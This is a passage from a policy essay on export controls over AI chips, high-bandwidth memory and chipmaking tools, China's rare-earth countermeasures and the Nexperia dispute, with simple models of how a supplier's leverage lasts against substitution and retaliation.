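China is also short of HBM, but for different reasons. The coalition will not sell it any, and its own factories waste most of what they make. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but Huawei to finish only 805,000 Ascend chips in total. They forecast that Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with the available memory, but could make more than 5 million if memory were unlimited.

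The figure of 5 million two-die chips is probably too high, because it would take 10 million good dies, more than three times the 3 million a year that *Innovation under Pressure* gives as an upper bound. But even 3 million dies are enough for 1.5 million chips, far more than Chinese HBM could supply that year. Memory would stop being the limit only if Chinese factories could make enough dies for at most a few hundred thousand chips, which is what BIS head Kessler suggested for 2025.

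Companies' behaviour also suggests that memory is the bottleneck. Stan reports that Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM, which makes sense only if Huawei can supply the rest of the chip. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said where its own HBM came from. Huawei's indicated price for a 950DT card has risen above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). This price rise is weaker evidence, since memory has become more expensive everywhere.

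The main bottleneck for AI chips in China has already shifted once, from dies to memory. SMIC struggled to produce Ascend dies at first, and Huawei relied on dies it had obtained from TSMC. The bottleneck may be starting to shift again by 2028, when Epoch AI expects each chip's weak performance to limit Huawei almost as much as memory supply does.

### Equipment bans and component bans

A coalition can withhold HBM itself or the machines that make it. A ban on HBM itself works quickly if the buyer has no stockpile. Based on Epoch AI's figures for production lags, a packager that receives no more stacks runs out of finished chips to ship about eight weeks later. But Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks before the December 2024 control, which extended that delay to more than a year.

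An equipment ban takes effect more slowly because factories can keep using the machines they have. It only prevents growth in production, and only after a factory has installed any machines it stockpiled. In Epoch AI's model, even if a memory factory stopped starting new wafers entirely, chips from earlier wafers would keep arriving for another five months.

Allies can lengthen the delay. Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands often match American equipment controls six months late or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese factories order years' worth of tools, and Japanese toolmakers charge them extra for fast delivery. Patel and colleagues add that neither country has matching controls on re-exports, so a machine may still reach China through another country.

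An equipment ban can restrain two of the three inputs in the formula, because DUV machines print both SMIC's logic chips and CXMT's memory chips. AI Frontiers notes that CXMT relies on stockpiled ASML machines. A ban also affects ordinary chips, which makes it more expensive for the toolmakers and harder for allies to accept.

To see how the two kinds of ban work over time, suppose the invented country's die supply grows by half each year, from 1.6 million in the first year to 3.6 million in the third. Its supply of stacks doubles each year, from 4 million to 16 million, including 800,000 imported stacks every year. Packaging is never the limit. The component ban stops the imports, but the country has its reserve of 1 million stacks. The equipment ban stops purchases of memory-making tools, but the country has already stored enough for the second year's growth.

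| Policy | Chips in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Component ban | 500,000 | 925,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Equipment ban | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Both | 500,000 | 925,000 | 900,000 |

The component ban takes effect first but stops mattering by the third year, when domestic factories make more memory than the country's supply of dies can use. The equipment ban has no effect for two years, then reduces chip output by 800,000. Together, the bans reduce third-year output by 900,000 chips, more than the sum of their separate effects, because the country needs imported memory stacks again once domestic production stops growing.

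These results depend on assumptions such as how many tools the country already has. If it had enough for three years, the equipment ban would have no effect in this period. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that CXMT has enough tools to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, so tighter rules on memory tools now might start to have an effect fairly soon.

AI Frontiers wants the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing the lithography machines it has already sold to China, so that they gradually deteriorate. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who has worked in lithography for 30 years, thinks this would be a disastrous mistake. According to the engineer, about 350 ASML immersion machines operate in China. If ASML stopped servicing them, Chinese toolmakers could take over the work, study the machines part by part and collect the performance data that ASML uses to improve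 its designs. The engineer wants ASML to keep selling China some immersion machines, because a factory with ASML tools has little reason to help a Chinese rival to ASML develop.

The point about data is plausible, and a component ban carries less of this risk because it doesn't leave a fleet of abandoned machines. The claim that sales can block a Chinese rival forever is much weaker, since Aishengna delivered its first immersion machines for testing while ASML was still selling to China. Chinese companies have also had years to take ASML machines apart. Both sides could be partly right about servicing, because output might fall for a few years while Chinese engineers learned from the machines, and then recover.

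A ban on finished chips can waste the HBM inside them, which other customers could have used. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia wrote off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s when the United States halted their sale in April 2025. Controls introduced without warning, as AI Frontiers recommends, are therefore safer for separate HBM stacks, which sellers can offer to someone else, than for processors designed for the Chinese market.

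### One control or several

The formula gives one reason to concentrate controls on a single stage. If memory is the limit, every stack denied reduces output, and denying dies as well has no further effect for now. Officials' time is also scarce. AI Frontiers describes BIS as short of resources and supports a requested budget of $303 million, a 60% increase. Each further control reduces allied goodwill and gives Chinese suppliers more customers. People's Daily Online reports that the Dutch prime minister has already condemned the MATCH Act as "extra-jurisdictional".

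However, a government that relies on one control has to know which input is scarcest, but published estimates of Chinese die production differ by more than a factor of ten. It also has to respond when a different input becomes the scarcest. In the invented country, a control on memory stops limiting output once the supply of stacks passes 6.4 million, because there are only enough dies for 800,000 chips. A second control that limits dies to 1 million has no effect at first, but it caps output at 500,000 chips however much memory the country makes or smuggles.

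Extra controls are therefore a kind of insurance. Within one stage, all four conditions have to hold. Across stages, it is enough for one control to hold, provided that it is tight enough to cap output alone. Suppose each condition has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that a single stage works as a control point is

$$0.9^4\approx 66\%$$

With three such stages, the chance that at least one works is

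$$1-(1-0.9^4)^3\approx 96\%$$

The real gain would be smaller, because controls on different stages rarely fail independently. If South Korea stopped cooperating, both Samsung's foundry and most of the world's HBM could become available to China. If BIS failed to investigate shell companies, it would miss hidden orders for both dies and memory.

Both AI Frontiers and Patel et al. favour several controls, and the evidence mostly supports them on memory. Banning HBM exports to China without also controlling the tools used to make HBM would protect CXMT from foreign competition while letting it buy the tools it needs to supply the Chinese market.

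After memory, the most useful stage to control is whichever would become scarce next if memory were plentiful. For China that is probably logic dies, so the existing limits on foundries and lithography tools are worth keeping even in years when they seem to have no effect on the number of AI chips. The links between stages do not justify controlling all of them. A ban on packaging tools, for example, would matter only if China's supply of dies and memory outgrew the packaging lines China is already building.

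## Whether leverage survives substitution and retaliation

China can respond to a cut-off by building its own supply, so that the next one hurts less, or by withholding something the other side needs. Critics of the chip controls cite both responses, arguing that using leverage destroys it and that China has leverage of its own.

The argument that using leverage destroys it depends on four claims. The first is that restrictions give Chinese companies a protected home market and their government a reason to pay for substitutes. The second is that China would not have built those substitutes anyway. The third is that the substitutes will be good enough, soon enough, to matter. The fourth is that the leverage lost later is worth more than what the restrictions achieve in the meantime.

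### Why a country pays for worse substitutes

Besides their measure of power, Clayton and colleagues model how countries defend themselves. Governments move first, and each can subsidise a domestic alternative to the hegemon's input or restrict how much of the input its companies use. The hegemon then threatens to cut companies off unless they meet its demands. As in that measure, the most it can demand is the difference between what a company earns with the input and without it.

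If a country earns 100 with the input and 60 without it, the hegemon can demand up to 40, which leaves the country with 60. If the country builds a substitute, it earns 80 without the input but only 90 with it, because the substitute costs money to support. The hegemon can then demand only 10, which leaves the country with 80. The country is right to build the substitute because it gains 20, even though the world as a whole is 10 poorer.

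In the paper's basic model, which is about financial services, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon completely. All of them end up worse off than if there had been no coercion and no defence against it.

The hegemon can therefore gain by committing to limit its demands. If it could bind itself never to demand more than 15, the country in the example would build nothing and keep 85 rather than 80, and the hegemon would get 15 rather than 10. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a hegemon can make such a promise through international organisations, and they see the liberal world order partly as a way of preserving American power.

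A target also doesn't have to replace everything a coalition supplies to weaken its leverage. In the three economists' formula for power, a coalition with a share $s$ loses half its power when the outside suppliers' share rises from $1-s$ to $\sqrt{1-s}$. If the coalition starts with 95%, outsiders have to grow from 5% to about 22%; if it starts with 90%, from 10% to about 32%.

Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 fits the model, which predicts defences such as restricting a foreign input to protect domestic suppliers. But the model is about coercion, and a promise of restraint has no value to a country that cannot buy the product at all. China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, so it is already harmed by going without one and has every reason to reduce that harm.

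### When two great powers contain each other

*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) adds a second hegemon. Each hegemon makes an upstream good, such as chips, and uses both hegemons' upstream goods to make a downstream product, such as AI services. Allied countries can use only one hegemon's AI, while "boundary" countries can use both.

1. Each hegemon sets a tax or subsidy on the chips it sells to the other.
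2. Each threatens to cut other countries off from its AI unless they pay, make political concessions or change whose AI they buy.
3. Everyone produces and trades.

A boundary country that refuses an American demand still has Chinese AI to fall back on. The better that AI is, the less the country has to fear, provided the two kinds of AI do similar jobs. With prices held fixed and one scaling constant set to 1, the paper's production function implies that American power over such a country is

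$$\frac{(a_{US}-K\,a_{CH})^2}{2(1-K^2)}$$

Here $a_{US}$ is what the first unit of American AI is worth to the buyer above its price, and $a_{CH}$ is the same for Chinese AI. $K$ is 0 if the two kinds of AI have separate uses and approaches 1 as they become interchangeable.

With $a_{US}=10$, $a_{CH}=8$ and $K=0.5$, the United States has a power of 24. If it restricts chip sales and $a_{CH}$ falls to 6, its power rises to about 33. If $K$ is 0 instead, its power is 50 with or without the restriction, so restricting sales only makes it lose some chip sales.

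A hegemon is more likely to choose the restrictive policy, which the paper calls containment, when its downstream product and its rival's are close substitutes and other countries find its own more attractive. Otherwise the hegemon and its rival accommodate each other. The hegemon may then even encourage other countries to buy the rival's AI, because the rival needs more of the hegemon's chips to produce it.

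The present situation looks more like the case for containment. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rates China as equal to the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but rates the G7 side as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing.

The model leaves out the main objection to containment, which is that China could replace American chips with its own. In the model, Chinese AI companies use American and Chinese chips in fixed proportions, so they cannot switch from one to the other, and the supply of chips never grows. It explains why the United States might want to restrict chips, but it can't be used to estimate how fast China would replace them.

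### What China was already doing

China was trying to become self-reliant in chips well before the October 2022 export controls. It set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second of about 204 billion in 2019. FDD (2025) cites this early start to argue against the claim that controls are self-defeating. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries* adds that reducing dependence on foreign chipmaking tools was official policy before the United States cut off ZTE in April 2018.

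Critics can reply that the United States was already putting pressure on China in the years just before 2022. The Asymmetric's *Checking China's chokeholds* describes how the American cut-offs of ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 alarmed Chinese industry and government. China's main science funding body started an emergency project on chokepoints, and state media published a list of 35 technologies in which the country urgently needed to depend less on foreigners. Comparing China before and after 2022 therefore misses some of the effect of earlier American restrictions. The 2014 fund is better evidence that China would have tried to replace foreign technology anyway, because it predates these cut-offs.

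Attempts at substitution can fail, though. The Asymmetric gives the example of ballpoint pens. China imported the tiny steel balls in their tips, so in 2011 the science ministry started a project to make them at home. Five years and 60 million yuan later, a state steelmaker announced success. But pen makers didn't want the new balls, which worked badly with their Swiss machines and their Japanese and German ink. China reportedly still imports 80% of its ballpoints.

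The Asymmetric tells this story as a warning against chasing the wrong breakthrough. The story also supports critics of export controls, because the steelmaker's problem was a lack of customers, and a foreign ban would have supplied them. Pen makers were free to keep buying imported balls, whereas American controls pushed Chinese chip factories to try domestic tools.

Continued sales can build up a rival too. CSIS points to Tesla, which greatly expanded the Chinese supply chain for electric cars. Those suppliers now also serve Tesla's Chinese competitors, which reportedly employ most of Tesla's early Chinese staff. CSIS does not claim that export controls would have prevented this.

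### What changed after 2022

The Chinese government spent more after 2022. A third national fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, cites an industry association's figure of more than $150 billion for Chinese chip funding from 2014 to 2030. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes the increased use of Chinese AI processors and the larger market share of Chinese toolmakers to a combination of public investment, orders to buy Chinese products, and companies' fear of losing foreign supplies.

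The effort is also better organised. *Innovation under Pressure*, in American Affairs, reports that roughly 2,000 companies are in the supply chain around Huawei and about 30 organisations are working on advanced lithography. Tech Policy Press reports that Huawei executives openly acknowledge that American policy contributed to this change.

TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* makes the boldest claim. It draws on a South China Morning Post report about a Morgan Stanley study of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026.

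| Share of companies listing | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working on a technology China treats as a chokepoint | Under 10% | About 20% |
| Contributing to supply-chain self-sufficiency | 41% | About 60% |

Morgan Stanley found 21 companies in the first group in 2026, 19 of them closely connected to semiconductors. This is decent evidence that investors and officials have changed their priorities, but poor evidence that the controls helped China overall. Morgan Stanley counted companies that sold shares, not products that work, and could not observe what would have happened in China without the controls. Chinese regulators also decide which companies may list, so a rising share of listings may partly reflect their preferences.

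Wessner's more modest view, that controls can only delay China, fits the rest of the evidence better. Controls can hold a country back while pushing it to work harder. China still has no EUV machine in production, its HBM production is only starting, and SMIC makes AI dies at low yields. But AI Central, a newsletter, reports that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026.

Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* argues that few people outside policy circles believe chokepoints can last long, and that they became a basis for policy before anyone had tested the idea. The evidence from chipmaking is mixed. EUV has been in mass production since about 2019 and ASML is still the only supplier, but China may start producing HBM in quantity about two years after the American export control. How long a chokepoint lasts seems to depend more on how hard the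 product is to make than on any general rule.

### How much delay is worth

Supporters of controls think a delay is valuable even if China eventually catches up. FDD says a delay gives the United States time to expand allied supply, tighten enforcement and deploy American AI faster than China can deploy its own.

CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, tested how fast China might catch up by assuming very high Huawei production.

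| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips (assumed) | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Computing power compared with Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's output grows fivefold in this projection, yet its share falls by more than half, which requires the computing power Nvidia sells to grow at least twelvefold in two years. The 2026 assumption is generous to Huawei, since Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips. The comparison with Nvidia shows only how far behind China is, and four million chips could still be enough for many military and commercial uses.

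Dividing 1 by the American lead in each of Rhodium Group's two scenarios gives the computing power available to Chinese companies as a share of the American total.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese production | 2030, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals and rented access | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| Tight controls | 8% | 6% | 20% |

In 2030, fast production adds 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy. Choosing deals over tight controls also adds 13 or 14 points, however fast China expands. By then, on these estimates, Chinese factories matter about as much as American policy. (This treats the American total as the same in every scenario.)

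Domestic production matters most under tight controls, because Chinese companies then have little other supply. Fast growth in domestic production more than triples their computing power under tight controls, but adds only about two-thirds under a policy of deals. Rhodium Group calls China's domestic expansion the dominant variable under tight controls towards the end of the period.

The same figures also indicate how much leverage Washington would have for future threats. Assume that tight controls remove only the chips and rentals that Washington can stop. Under a policy of deals, those chips and rentals would still provide about 70% of China's computing power in 2030 if domestic production is slow, and about 40% if it is fast. A sudden cut-off would hurt badly in either case, whereas after years of tight controls there would be almost nothing left to cut off. Advocates of selling to China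 are right on this point, provided Beijing lets its companies become that dependent.

The claim that leverage destroys itself is therefore partly right. Controls have clearly given Chinese suppliers more customers and more money. But China started developing substitutes before the controls, and the hardest ones are still years away. None of these studies measures how much faster China is moving than it would have without the controls.

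### China's rare-earth controls

The United States and its allies also depend on China, most obviously for rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of them go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Within weeks, Ford closed a factory. In July, according to Electronics360, Washington lifted the restrictions it had imposed in May on selling chip-design software to China, and China eased some of its mineral controls in exchange. American companies dominate that software, so Washington gave up a restriction where its position looked very strong.

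In October China went much further. It added five more rare earths to its list, along with some processing equipment and battery materials, and for the first time claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this claim with what the United States has long done for semiconductors. Tom's Hardware reports that China's rule covered products in which the listed materials made up at least 0.1% of the value. For a $100 million machine, that is $100,000 of rare earths, whereas the ordinary American rule for sales to China requires more than $25 million of controlled content. China also said it would review exports for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment case by case, so the rule reached the same supply chain that the United States was restricting.

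Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, then agreed a truce with Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025), Fortune (2025) and Outlook Business' *China to End Rare Earths Export Controls, Probes on US Companies* report the main terms.

| China agreed to | The United States agreed to |
|---|---|
| Suspend the October controls for a year | Suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year |
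| Restart trade from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker | Drop the planned 100% tariff |
| Resume buying American soybeans | Halve the tariffs it had tied to fentanyl |
| Lift its retaliation over American shipping measures | Keep some "reciprocal" tariffs on hold for another year |

China's threat led Washington to suspend its newest restriction, which was then a month old. The suspension does not cover the older controls on AI chips, HBM and chipmaking tools.

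Pillsbury pointed out that China also kept many of its mineral controls, including the April licences. In October 2025 the White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. After Trump and Xi met again in May 2026, it said only that China would address shortages of certain rare earths, such as yttrium and scandium. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing after Trump-Xi summit* points out this change and interprets it as implicit acceptance of the licences.

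By early December 2026 the measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| China's October 2025 controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| The US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The suspensions of the October controls and the Affiliates Rule now end on the same day. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that both governments extended the suspensions on 9 November while negotiating a wider trade deal. If one government lets its measure take effect, the other can respond by letting its own take effect too.

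Retaliation hasn't stopped every new American control. BIS issued the remote-access rule and listed Megaspeed in November. The day after the listing, China still extended its suspension of the gallium ban, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Beijing may still respond in January. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from fully committing to tight controls, and thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between its two scenarios.

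### Rare earths and the four conditions

Rare earths meet the condition of few suppliers. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, so refiners elsewhere would have to increase their output at least tenfold to replace China's.

China's legal position in rare earths is stronger than the American position in chips, at least over its own exports, because the refineries are on its territory and it needs no ally's consent. Its claim over products made abroad is much weaker. A Dutch or Korean factory obeys American rules partly because it cannot work without American machines and servicing. China would have to enforce its rule on foreign-made products by refusing more rare earths to factories that disobeyed. That might well work, but Beijing suspended the rule after about a month, so nobody knows whether it would.

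The nine years a typical mine takes suggest that substitutes will be slow to arrive, but buyers can cope in other ways. Many products need only small amounts of rare earths, so a manufacturer can store a year's supply cheaply. Tom's Hardware noted that the truce gave companies time to stockpile and look for other sources. In the one-line formula, China's power would halve if the share from outside China were about 32% instead of 10%, and Western governments can pay for refineries without inventing anything as difficult as an EUV machine. Rare earths therefore seem to give more leverage than lithography over a few months but less over ten years.

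China can only partly observe where the material goes. Chinese officials learn something from each licence application about who buys it and why. After that, powders and magnets are easy to resell and hard to identify, like HBM. A finished motor contains too little dysprosium to notice from outside. The 0.1% rule would have required companies worldwide to trace such quantities through their suppliers, and China would have had to rely mostly on the companies' honesty.

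China may look for more leverage of this kind. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies on 63 tech sectors* (2026) reports that Chinese scientists have listed 63 fields in which export restrictions might be useful. The list is a proposal by researchers, and many of the fields would probably fail at least one of the four conditions.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and single transistors, in huge numbers for cars and other products. It is based in the Netherlands, but a Chinese company, Wingtech, owns it.

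On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared that important technology and production would leave Europe. BIS published the Affiliates Rule the same day. Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the rule extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia.

On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers soon ran short. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages. After the Trump-Xi truce China began to exempt some shipments, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. The company stayed divided. Its Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to the main Chinese plant in October, in a dispute over payment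 and control.

These chips can be a chokepoint, although most lists would not treat them as one because they cost very little and several other companies make similar ones. One missing diode can hold up a whole car, and a carmaker has to test a replacement part before using it, which can take months. Whether a substitute counts therefore depends on how soon buyers can use it, and in October 2025 the carmakers had only weeks.

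The dispute also involved production stages under different governments. The wafers were made in Europe and packaged in China, so either side could stop the supply of finished chips. AI chip production is similarly split when a company sends dies to another country for packaging, although the coalition keeps nearly all packaging among its own members.

### When to use a chokepoint

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says the United States traditionally changed its export controls when a threat, a technology or an adversary's behaviour changed, and did not use them as bargaining chips. In 2025 and 2026, the United States and China traded controls for tariffs and soybeans, among other things. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the mixture of restriction and bargaining the "worst of both worlds" because suppliers cannot plan around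 it.

Denial and coercion seem to call for opposite timing, as in Fishman's Taiwan example. Denial works best while the target has no substitute, but a threat works only if the target is still dependent when the crisis comes.

How much leverage a state preserves by delaying a ban depends on how fast dependence would fall without one. Suppose Chinese dependence on some input starts at 100 and would fall by 25% a year under a ban, reaching 24 after five years. If it would fall by 15% a year without a ban, waiting leaves it at 44, so the state keeps 20 more points of dependence for a later threat. If it would fall by 22% a year, waiting leaves it at 29, and the state has given up five years of denying China the input to keep 5 points. China's long record of seeking self-reliance makes the second case more plausible than advocates of selling usually admit. The pen makers are a reason to doubt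 it, since they kept buying imports for as long as they could.

A threat also has to come with a believable promise to hold back if the target complies. Beijing has no reason to comply if it thinks Washington wants the largest possible lead whatever China does. Sullivan's description of the controls as a way to keep that lead suited a strategy of denial but weakened coercion. The reversals over the H20 and H200 weakened it further, because Chinese buyers learned that access could end for reasons unrelated to their government's conduct.

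The conflict is less severe if a state decides for each product whether to deny it now or hold the threat in reserve. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China an EUV machine, so China has no dependence on these machines for the coalition to preserve by waiting. HBM is also better suited to denial, since memory limits Chinese output now and CXMT expects to make far more HBM by 2028. Servicing for ASML's DUV machines is the best threat to hold in reserve, because Chinese factories still depend on it and ending it would push them to learn to do it themselves. The MATCH Act would use up that threat in peacetime, although it would also slow SMIC and CXMT sooner.

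China has a simpler choice with rare earths. It gains little from denying them permanently, because customers would pay for other refineries and not come back. By suspending the October controls for a year, and then for two months, China can maintain the threat without carrying it out. But every magnet buyer still has the April licences as a reminder that China could cut off supply, and a short suspension gives those buyers a reason and time to find another supplier.
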